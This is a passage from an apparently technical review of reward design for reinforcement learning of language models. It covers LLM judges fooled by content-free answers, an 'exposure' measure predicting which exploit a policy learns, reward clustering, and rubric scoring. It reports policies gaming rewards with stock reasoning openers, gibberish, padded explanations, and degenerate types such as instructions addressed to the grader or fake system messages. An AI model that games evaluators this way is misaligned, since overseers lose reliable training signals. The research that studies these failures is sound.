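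Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run that collapsed because of false passes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. A 72-billion-parameter model compared each response with a reference answer and output yes or no, for a reward of 1 or 0. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved far from the reference model despite a KL penalty. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its outputs were the same stock phrase introducing reasoning that never followed. The judge still passed about 90% of the outputs.

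This judge agreed well with human graders on normal answers, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet across five benchmarks it passed an average of 66.8% of responses that contained only punctuation or a phrase that opens a line of reasoning. The rate was 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1, two OpenAI models of the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Hiding the question from the 72-billion-parameter judge cut its false passes from 87.6% to zero on school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Asking for reasoning before the verdict and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help, and on school maths this combination raised a smaller judge's false-pass rate from 12.8% to 87.6%.

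Retraining the judge works better, at least against known exploits. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned judges on 20,000 opening sentences of real solutions, all labelled as fails, and the new judges almost never passed the content-free responses. They did not test these judges in reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi tested a similar defence while training a policy. Without it, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Retraining the judge on discovered exploits prevented every such collapse, but a new search still found responses that the retrained judges passed 8.75% to 31% of the time.

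### A more accurate verifier that policies exploited more

Verifiers built from hand-written rules tend to make the opposite error and reject correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that the answers these verifiers accept are almost always correct, but that the verifiers reject about 14% of correct answers, often because of an unexpected format. To fix this, they had a small language model recheck the answers the rules rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 57.3 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for training on the rules alone.

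They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. Among answers the rules had rejected, it recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it passed were correct, up from 68%. Training against it looked normal for about 450 iterations. Then the reward surged while the number of correct answers, judged by GPT-4o as an independent check, fell. The policy had learned to reply with a single symbol or long gibberish. Even the best checkpoint averaged only 55.6. On a second maths dataset, training with the fine-tuned verifier led to a score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rules alone. On science questions, the policy scored 36.4% before training and 35.9% after.

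A verifier that outputs its verdict without writing out any reasoning was much more resistant to exploitation. The gap between its reward and GPT-4o's check never exceeded 0.004. Huang and colleagues suggest that a response has more opportunity to influence the judge when the judge writes out its reasoning.

Static tests did not fully predict these outcomes. Before fine-tuning, the small model passed 23.6% of lone symbols and 20.8% of gibberish, and no policy exploited it. After fine-tuning, it passed 29.5% of lone symbols and only 10.6% of gibberish, yet the policy learned to fool it with gibberish. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policies had been too weak to find the original model's flaws.

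### Exposure

A policy can learn a degenerate answer only if it sometimes produces that answer and the judge sometimes passes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure they call *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure}_f = N\,\hat{p}_f\,a_f$$

Here $\hat{p}_f$ is the share of the policy's responses that are of type $f$ before reinforcement learning, $a_f$ is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts that type, and $N$ is the number of responses per training step (256 in this study). Exposure is therefore the expected number of false passes of type $f$ per step.

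Lyu and colleagues studied 14 types of degenerate answer, including lone symbols, random characters, bare claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the grader. They measured each judge's false-acceptance rate on 471 maths problems. To vary the policy's tendency to produce each type independently, they first created three starting policies by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by degenerate ones. Each type made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, with the order varying between types.

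They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with a pass/fail judge as the only reward and no KL penalty. Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges, nine used three judges held back to test the predictions, and three were controls without seeding. They counted a type as exploited when its false passes, as a share of all outputs on the evaluation problems, rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

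In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first type exploited had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-acceptance rate in only six of those runs and the highest starting frequency in only two. In five, it had neither. The timing also fitted the explanation, since doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation. On the fitted curve, exploitation occurs at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4.

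Exposure also explains why policies in Huang and colleagues' results exploited the fine-tuned verifier more often than the original model, although the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). With the same starting policies and hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted an answer consisting of one particular symbol on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. Averaging over all answers of that type had hidden most of this difference.

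The 12-to-6 result is less decisive than it looks. The 12 runs came from only three starting policies, and the false-acceptance rate alone was already good at separating exploited types from the rest. It ranked a randomly chosen exploited type above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time in the core runs, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Six further runs tested exposure more directly by seeding just two types, chosen so that one factor pointed to the wrong type. Two of them looked like this:

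| Run | Type of answer | Share of responses | False-acceptance rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | Claim of correctness with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Claim of correctness with no working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The type with the higher exposure won in all six, each time within the range of steps that Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance.

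Fixing one flaw does not necessarily stop the exploitation. In each of four more runs, a rule rejected one type of degenerate answer, and the policy exploited another type instead. Exposure correctly predicted that type in three of the four runs. Blocking the type that the policy had exploited in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

Exposure predicts which type of exploit takes over first, but in three of the six two-type runs, the other type later replaced it. This can happen because pass/fail verdicts, averaged over many problems, still rank one exploit above another. Suppose the judge accepts the first type on 61% of problems, and that type now fills nearly every group. A type that the judge accepts on 90% of problems then scores above the group average and spreads, provided the policy still produces it.

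### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

All 12 cases of exploitation came from the 21 seeded runs on problems that the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred in the 12 runs on problems it had solved five to seven times, even for types with exposures as high as 9.4.

Group normalization explains part of the difference, because a pass gets a larger advantage when few other responses pass. In a group of eight, a degenerate answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only pass, but 0.38 if six honest answers also pass. Early in training, the vulnerable judges passed 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so the advantage for a false pass was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. Without division by the standard deviation, the ratio would still be about 2.2.

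The failures of a degenerate answer matter too. In groups where a share $q$ of responses pass, a type that the judge accepts with probability $a$ has an average advantage of roughly

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A type of degenerate answer that the judge accepts 61% of the time has an average advantage of about 0.98 when 21% of responses pass and −0.06 when 64% pass. On easy problems, the policy does at least as well by trying to solve them, so training slightly discourages the degenerate answer. Multiplying the average advantage by the type's starting frequency separated exploited from unexploited types better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%), mainly because it gave lower ranks to types that did not become more common on easy problems.

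The easy and hard sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Lyu and colleagues still found the gap in advantages when they looked only at problems from one source, but they did not train on a single-source set.

### What seeding leaves open

Without seeding, only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 degenerate types. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03, and no type with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs. None of the three control runs led to exploitation. The study therefore shows which flaw a policy exploits first when several are available, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training makes them available. It also used one small policy, integer-answer maths problems and a fixed list of types, and a larger policy might find others.

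Sampling more responses can partly replace seeding. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per batch, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues. At that batch size, a rate of 19 degenerate answers in 174,760 would produce almost one per step. This is only an illustration, because their policy was a different model. By iteration 450, that policy had generated about 3.7 million responses, compared with 76,800 in a full run of the exposure study.

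Some exploits are also close to normal behaviour. Honest answers often start with a phrase that announces reasoning, so a policy can arrive at the exploit in Zhao and colleagues' run by stopping after that phrase. *Gaia2* (2026) reports another exploit that nobody deliberately seeded. An agent training on search tasks learned to put increasingly complex code into the text it submitted, which led the language model inside the verifier to pass wrong results. Adding a check on the submission's style stopped this.

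### Which false passes spread

The damage from learnable errors varies widely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic and added errors to an otherwise perfect pass/fail verifier. Random errors only slowed learning, as Rad and colleagues' theory predicts. When the verifier also passed any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every response earned a reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving.

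When the judge passed every response containing a trigger word, the effect depended on the word. With a polite opening word, the model mostly kept its correct arithmetic and added the word, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With the name of a programming language, it wrote code-like text followed by a made-up number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier. When a trigger word earned a pass only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

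False passes can be harmless in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe programming tasks with incomplete tests, where false passes raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests. The share of false passes did not grow over 800 steps.

One possible reason is that a wrong program that passes an incomplete test works on one task, while a content-free response can work on nearly all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated this factor with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. The verifier always accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, which kept its error rate constant while the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied. Exact optimization with a KL penalty would have kept false passes at their initial 12.8% of accepted responses. In real training, they fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong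 answer and averaged 16.0% when all 64 shared one.

This happens because all the problems share the model's parameters. Training on a problem where the verifier accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one where the verifier rejects it does the opposite. As a first approximation, the answer spreads if the verifier accepts it on a share of problems larger than the policy's pass rate, which matches the comparison of $a$ with $q$ in the exposure study. The 16.0% average is unreliable because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median below the starting level. But at three times the learning rate, false passes increased in all ten runs when the problems shared a wrong answer.

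### What a rising pass rate can hide

Pass/fail rewards can prevent gradual reward hacking. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute which features of the request mattered. A graded reward checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with extra features, and its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

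A pass/fail reward for naming the right decision did not cause padding. Soon after training began, nearly every response passed, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal and the true score ended at 0.714, about where it had started. Training on the exact score, which graded the reasons for the decision, raised it to 0.871. Because the pass/fail reward checked the decision instead of the reasons, the comparison does not show what binarizing the graded reward would do.

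The training record cannot show when false passes have taken over, because a different split between correct answers and false passes would have produced exactly the same rewards and updates. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses this to prove that no monitor relying only on the verifier's feedback can tell whether false passes exist, and that no correction relying only on that feedback can be guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. The paper's correction uses outside checks of some accepted responses. It reversed the decline in a language model whose accuracy had been falling while its reward rose.

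## Sorting continuous scores into a few grades

The reward model in Viswanathan and colleagues' Wimbledon example made two different errors. It scored the two correct answers, Djokovic and Farah, 18 points apart, which is oversensitivity. It also scored the wrong answer, Sock, above Farah, which is a ranking mistake. Most accuracy tests for reward models mainly measure ranking mistakes, so Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two errors separately.

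They choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ and treat any smaller score gap as no difference. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, with true qualities $u(a)$ and $u(b)$, *discriminative ability* is

$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) - r(b) > \epsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

and *specificity*, the complement of oversensitivity, is

$$S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

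With a tolerance of 1 point, the Wimbledon scores have a discriminative ability of one half, because the judge places Djokovic above Sock but not Farah above Sock. Their specificity is zero, because the two equally good answers are 18 points apart.

### The theoretical case for a threshold

The simplest model in the paper has two levels of quality, 0 for bad responses and 1 for good ones, and a judge whose score equals the quality plus noise drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. Bad responses therefore score between −0.5 and 0.5 and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5, so the judge never ranks a bad response above a good one.

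The difference between two such noise terms lies between −1 and 1 and is most often near zero. Working out the probabilities gives $D(\epsilon) = 1 - \epsilon^2/2$ and $S(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon - \epsilon^2$ for the raw score:

| Tolerance | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ability | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

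A judge that ranks responses perfectly can therefore have zero specificity. A larger tolerance improves specificity but makes the judge miss real differences, and the average of the two measures never exceeds 5/6. A pass mark at 0.5 avoids this trade-off by giving every good response 1 and every bad one 0, so both measures equal 1 at any tolerance below 1.

This result depends on strong assumptions: quality has only two levels, the noise is too small to make good and bad scores overlap, and the developer knows where to put the pass mark for each prompt. With the mark at 0.6 instead of 0.5, a tenth of good responses fail, and 18% of pairs of good responses get different rewards. If tied pairs are as often good as bad, an error of more than about 0.18 in the pass mark makes the threshold worse than the best result for the raw score.

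Viswanathan and colleagues relax the second assumption by using normally distributed noise, so that good and bad scores overlap. They prove that a threshold halfway between the average good score and the average bad score still beats the raw score on the average of the two measures, for every noise level and every tolerance from 0 up to 1. If the average scores are two standard deviations apart, the raw score ranks the good response higher 92% of the time and the bad one higher 8% of the time. The threshold reduces the wrong rankings to 2.5%, but it also reduces the correct ones to 71% and leaves the two responses tied 27% of the time.

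Whether that is a good trade depends on how common ties (pairs of equal quality) are. The proof gives the two measures equal weight, but accuracy over all pairs weights specificity by the share of ties and discriminative ability by the share of other pairs. At least about half of all pairs are ties when quality has only two levels, but ties are rarer when it has many, so the lost rankings matter more.

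The theory also assumes random noise and does not cover training. Two judges can have the same specificity even if only one makes errors in a pattern that a policy can learn.

### How reward clustering works

In practice nobody knows the right threshold for each prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues' algorithm, *reward clustering*, looks for natural groups among the scores instead. It needs no retraining of the reward model and works in four steps:

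1. The reward model scores every response to a prompt. It then scores each one four more times with *dropout*, which randomly switches off a small part of the network (2% in the experiments). The standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ of these scores estimates how uncertain the judge is about response $i$.
2. For each pair, the algorithm calculates the probability that the two scores lie within $\Delta$ points of each other, treating both as normally distributed.
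3. Starting with every response in its own cluster, it keeps merging the most similar clusters, as long as every pair in the merged cluster has a probability above a cutoff $p^*$.
4. It ranks the clusters by their average score and uses the ranks, which are consecutive integers, as rewards.

Let $d$ be the gap between the two scores, $s$ the standard deviation of that gap, with $s^2 = \hat\sigma_i^2 + \hat\sigma_j^2$, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The probability in the second step is then

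$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - d}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta + d}{s}\right)$$

The five explanations of the blue sky, A to E, have scores of 8.0, 5.5, 4.5, 1.0 and −2.0. If $\Delta = 4$, $p^* = 0.8$ and every $\hat\sigma_i$ is 0.5, B and C merge first, since they almost certainly lie within 4 points of each other. D and E also merge, with a probability of 92%. A is close enough to B (98%) but not to C (76%), so it stays alone. The rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and C, and 0 for D and E. After group normalization, A has an advantage of 1.60, compared with 1.31 using the raw scores. Clustering removed the difference between B and C but increased the weight on the top response. If A scored highest because it was longer, training now pushes the policy harder toward long answers.

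For two responses with the same score, more uncertainty makes it less likely that they lie within $\Delta$ of each other. If every $\hat\sigma_i$ were 3 in the example, this probability would be only 65% for two identical scores, and they would stay in separate clusters. When the gap between scores is larger than $\Delta$, the probability is always below one half, so with any cutoff above one half, as in all the experiments, uncertainty can prevent a merger but never cause one. This seems odd, since a judge that is unsure of its scores has less reason to rank one response above another.

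Averaging the dropout scores would not help either. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the average is also a fixed reward function, so a policy can hack it like the original. Clustering uses dropout only to estimate the spread of the scores.

Clustering would not fix the Wimbledon scores either. Viswanathan and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 10 points for two of their reward models. At that setting, Farah and Sock would probably share a grade, and Djokovic would stay above both. This would turn the mistaken ranking of Sock over Farah into a tie, but the two correct answers, Djokovic and Farah, would still get different rewards.

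### Results on a benchmark with tied answers

The Ties section of RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, contains prompts with one or more correct answers and at least three incorrect ones. Viswanathan and colleagues treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all incorrect ones as equally bad. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance to 10% of their spread. They compared clustering with the raw score and with a median split, which passes the top half of the responses. The table gives discriminative ability followed by specificity, in percent:

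| Reward model | Raw score | Median split | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

The median split loses about 30 points of discriminative ability because it passes half the responses regardless of how many are correct. If three of ten answers are correct and the judge ranks all three at the top, two incorrect answers pass with them. Each incorrect answer that passes ties with all three correct ones, so discriminative ability falls to 71% even though the ranking was perfect. Clustering can put the boundary just below the third answer. For Skywork V1, clustering raised specificity by 10 points and lowered discriminative ability by only 2.

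The gain was large only for GRM, whose specificity nearly doubled. Both Skywork models still gave clearly different rewards to about half the pairs of equally good answers. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores and averaging four dropout scores mostly had little effect or made results worse.

Clustered scores did worse than raw scores for all four models under the benchmark's own scoring. Skywork V1, for example, fell from 80.2 to 69.8. Most of the benchmark score comes from a test in which a prompt passes only if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, so a single tie between a correct and an incorrect answer fails the prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that this scoring does not penalize oversensitivity enough, and consider training experiments a more direct test.

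The clustering settings $\Delta$ and $p^*$ were chosen separately for each type of reward model, using 13 handwritten prompts with answers already sorted into equally good groups. $\Delta$ varies from 10 for the Skywork models to 0.08 for ArmoRM, whose scores have a much smaller range. A 10-point lead is usually read to mean that 99.995% of people would prefer the higher-scoring response. A tolerance that large makes sense only if the Skywork scores greatly exaggerate real preferences, as the gap between Djokovic and Farah suggests.

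Skywork V1's average on the two measures hardly changed with the number of dropout passes, staying between 70.7 and 70.9 with 3, 4, 8 or 12 passes. But these averages are almost the same as the raw score's 70.8, whereas clustering with four passes reached 74.9 in the main comparison. The test therefore seems to have used settings under which clustering changed little, which makes it less informative about the number of passes.

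### Training on clustered scores

To test whether clustering keeps a policy from exploiting a known bias, Viswanathan and colleagues built two reward models biased toward hedged language ("possibly", "maybe"). They sampled responses to prompts with checkable instructions and sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether their language was hedged or confident. Most of the preference pairs compared a correct response with an incorrect one in the same style. The rest, 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for the other, compared two equally correct responses, with the hedged one always marked as preferred.

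Policies trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse. With 20% spurious pairs, they also hedged heavily. Given a riddle, the raw-score policy answered that it was a casino, and by step 112 it was adding "possibly" throughout its answer. With clustered scores, the policy settled on a sensible answer by step 64 and kept it. Across the test prompts, hedging rose modestly with clustering, but the policy kept its ability to follow instructions.

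Clipping performed well with 10% spurious pairs but very badly with 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the spurious preference is strong, clipping harms the main goal without stopping the exploit. This is plausible because clipping removes differences at the top and bottom of the score range, which may reflect correctness. It keeps differences in the middle, where a policy can still earn the hedging bonus.

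The second experiment used the four existing reward models from the benchmark test to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training set had 30,000 maths and instruction-following prompts and 30,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and no verifier supplied any reward. Training used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, two KL coefficients and three runs per setting. The policies were then tested on two maths benchmarks and one for instruction following, giving 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the paper reports no significant declines.

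The results on MATH, where the model scored 47.2% before training, give a more mixed picture. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over three runs:

| Reward model | Raw, KL 0.01 | Clustered, KL 0.01 | Raw, KL 0.05 | Clustered, KL 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
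| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |

With Skywork V2, accuracy was lower with clustering at both KL coefficients, by 2.3 and 18.2 points. Neither decline counts as significant, because the error ranges overlap. At the higher coefficient, one of the three clustered runs collapsed, but the overlap criterion could never have identified such a collapse as a significant decline. If two runs score 50% and one scores zero, the average is 33% with a standard deviation of 29, so the error range extends to 62%, above the score of the two successful runs. Clustered training with ArmoRM also produced a degenerate policy on MATH at the lower coefficient. In these cases the model answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the test question, which also happened in raw-score training.

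Clustering produced large gains only where training on raw scores had made the model worse. With GRM at the lower KL coefficient, clustering raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 45.9%, still below its accuracy before this training. Keeping the raw scores and raising the coefficient to 0.05 worked better, at 48.5%. At that coefficient, clustering improved the results with GRM and Skywork V1 by less than a point. Clustering helped mostly by limiting the damage from a bad reward, as the sigmoid did in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

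This evidence all comes from one base model and one algorithm, GRPO. GRPO may also benefit most from removing near-ties, because it divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences between scores. The extra scoring passes lengthened training by about 15%. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discretization may slow learning and so lower the best performance a model can reach.

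### Scores near a boundary

Any division of scores into grades separates some close scores and groups others that are further apart. For example, rounding to one decimal place separates 0.84 from 0.86 but gives 0.76 and 0.84 the same grade.

Rounding scores into grades can leave a policy with just as much incentive to exploit a small bias in the judge. Suppose a compliment adds 0.01 to every score and the grades are 0.1 wide. If scores are spread evenly, the compliment moves one response in ten over a boundary, and each of those gains 0.1. The average gain is 0.01, the same as without rounding, though the signal is noisier. Grades weaken the incentive only when few responses score just below a boundary, for example because the scores form separate clumps with the boundaries between them.

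Reward clustering looks for such clumps, but it has to cut somewhere even if there are none. Suppose four responses score 0.83, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.87, with $\Delta = 0.035$ and almost no uncertainty. The algorithm merges the first two and the last two, then stops, because 0.83 and 0.87 are too far apart to share a cluster. So 0.84 and 0.86 get different grades even though they differ by only 0.02, well within $\Delta$, and group normalization turns the difference into advantages of −1 and 1. A response's grade therefore depends on which other responses the policy wrote, since the middle two would have shared a grade if the policy had produced only them.

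Human graders also have trouble at the boundaries between grades. In *SoliReward*, a method for training reward models on generated video, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that five-point scales create artificial gaps when annotators give similar borderline videos a 3 and a 4. They instead asked annotators to pass or fail each video on one narrow criterion. Five annotators agreed on these verdicts 77% of the time, but only 55% of the time when comparing two videos. Narrow criteria can reduce disagreement about where the boundary lies, but similar videos near it can still receive different verdicts.

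### How many grades

Few experiments vary the number of grades while holding everything else fixed. Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came close in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find the right place to click on a screenshot, given an instruction such as "Open a new tab". They measured how far each click landed inside or outside the target's outline and sorted that distance into two, four, six or eight reward levels between −1 and 1.

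| Reward levels | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on three benchmarks (%) | 65.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 64.8 |

Feizi and colleagues chose six levels, but the differences are too small to support any choice. Grades also have little chance to reduce reward hacking in this task, because the reward is a measured distance to a known target and there are no judge errors for coarser grades to hide. The benchmarks count any click inside the outline as correct, so the two-level reward already matches the goal.

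They had also tried a continuous reward, which fell gradually with distance outside the target, and found that it gave a weak learning signal. Judging from the formula, the signal was weak because a near miss could score almost as high as a hit, such as 0.98 instead of 1. Their training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other responses but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in reward produces a small update. A two-level reward of −1 or 1 makes that difference a hundred times as large, which is useful here because only the hit is correct.

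The number of grades seemed to matter much more to Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*. They trained a model to judge two candidate solutions to a problem, one correct and one incorrect. The model rated its confidence in each, and the reward depended on how far the rating of the correct solution exceeded the other. They compared a four-point scale (−2, −1, 1 and 2) with one that ran from 0 to 10:

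| | Scale from 0 to 10 | Four-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, familiar domain (%) | 37 | 56 |
| Right at least once in 16 attempts, familiar domain (%) | 85 | 83 |
| Average accuracy, new domain (%) | 50 | 53 |
| Right at least once in 16 attempts, new domain (%) | 82 | 82 |

The coarser scale made the model much more consistent but did not increase the share of problems it could ever get right. Garg and colleagues attribute the improvement in consistency to a clearer learning signal, without tiny amounts of partial credit. But the model being trained wrote the ratings, so using the scale was part of its task. It may find four labels with stated meanings easier to use than eleven numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a coarser reward, whereas sorting a separate judge's scores into four grades would.

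Their paper also points out that with more than two grades, a wrong response can score above the group average and so get a positive advantage. This can't happen with a pass/fail reward, because a failing response never scores above the average. In one of their examples, a model preferred the wrong solution by a small margin and got a reward of −1. The group average was −1.125, so training reinforced the mistake. In a representative batch from early in a GRPO run, 18% of responses were wrong but had positive advantages. Their remedy, CoRPO, keeps the baseline at or above the lowest reward that counts as correct. It slightly lowered average accuracy in the training domain and slightly raised it in the other domain.

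Reinforcing the least bad failure can help, since it may be a step towards a correct answer. It is riskier when the differences in grade among failures reflect the judge's quirks, because the policy then learns those quirks from the prompts it cannot solve.

### Reward models that learn ties

A developer can also train the reward model to give equally good responses similar scores, instead of coarsening the scores afterward. Standard training uses only pairs with a winner and a loser. It pushes their scores apart but doesn't limit how much the scores of good responses can differ from one another. Lian and colleagues argue that a few good videos sharing some superficial feature can therefore get very high scores, and a policy then learns to imitate that feature.

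They added pairs of videos that had both passed and labelled them as ties. For a pair with a score gap of $d$, the loss is

$$L = -\mu \log \sigma(d) - (1-\mu)\log \sigma(-d)$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the first video is better and 0.5 if the two tie. For a clear winner, a larger gap always lowers the loss. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the gap is zero. The reward model still produces continuous scores, so there are no boundaries, but good videos crowd together near the top of the range.

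Lian and colleagues trained the video generator HunyuanVideo with three versions of the reward model and tested the results with two automatic measures, one for how realistic people look and one for the quality of motion:

| Training pairs for the reward model | Reward model accuracy (%) | Human realism | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training of the generator | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
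| Winner and loser only | 77.6 | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Plus ties between passing videos | 78.3 | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Plus ties between failing videos as well | 77.8 | 0.870 | 0.069 |

The reward models were almost equally accurate, yet ties between passing videos clearly improved the generator, and ties between failing videos undid the gain. Two videos can fail for very different reasons, and one may be much worse than the other, so labelling them as a tie teaches the reward model something false. For any criterion, Lian and colleagues propose that developers label two passing responses as a tie only if neither could be noticeably better than the other. Two correct final answers in maths would meet this condition, but two well-written essays probably would not.

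Their other results are evidence against very coarse scores. Adding a loss that trained the reward model to classify videos as pass or fail left its accuracy at 78.3% but narrowed the average score gap between good and bad videos by a fifth. The generator trained with this reward model scored 0.883 for realism and 0.115 for motion, both lower than without the extra loss. Lian and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrower gap, but group normalization cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores, so the extra loss must also have changed their relative spacing, perhaps by removing useful differences within each class. All of these results come from video generation, and Lian and colleagues do not report repeated runs.

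People can also supply finer labels than win, lose or tie. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) lets annotators choose from several levels of preference, each with a value between 0 and 1, and trains the reward model with a loss of the same form as Lian and colleagues'. If "slightly better" has a value of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the score gap is about 1.1 points, whereas with a plain "better" label the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Finer labels can thus keep a reward model from exaggerating small differences.

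*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats levels of preference strength as ordered categories and fits them with ordinal regression, a standard method that normally estimates a continuous score and learns the thresholds that divide it into categories. On new examples, its models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. The categories describe comparisons between responses, and a policy trained on the underlying score still receives a fine-grained reward, possibly a better calibrated one. Viswanathan and colleagues, however, consider ordinal reward models structurally identical to discretized ones.

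## How summing pass/fail checklist items rebuilds a fine score

Developers often use rubrics for tasks that have no reference answer for a verifier to check, such as giving medical advice. A language model judges each rubric item pass/fail, but the policy trains on the total score.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula. Let $w_i$ be the weight of item $i$, and let $c_i(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge finds that response $y$ meets the item and 0 otherwise. The reward is the weighted share of items met:

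$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Language models wrote the rubrics and labeled each item essential, important, optional or pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A response meets a pitfall item by avoiding a particular mistake, so meeting it adds to the reward. The weighted sum remained the most common choice in late 2026, and *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a version of it.

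### The number of possible rewards

Ten equally weighted items allow only 11 different rewards, but if the weights double from 1 to 512, each of the 1,024 possible sets of verdicts has a different total. Most rubrics fall between these extremes. One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and its weights allow 34 different rewards. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) weights all items equally in its instruction-following runs but uses 10 to 40 items per prompt, which allows up to 41 different rewards.

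Under group normalization, if one response meets 31 of 40 items and all the others in its group meet 30, it gets the same advantage as if it had met all 40.

The average reward depends on the pass rate of each item. If $p_i$ is the probability that a response from the policy meets item $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This holds even when the verdicts on different items are related, so the policy can raise its reward by improving on any one item. With ten equally weighted items, a habit that raises one item's pass rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the average reward.

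### How easy items make up for a missed essential one

The invented rubric below uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights to score two answers to why the sky is blue. The short answer is correct. The long one includes several extras but wrongly says that the sky reflects the sea.

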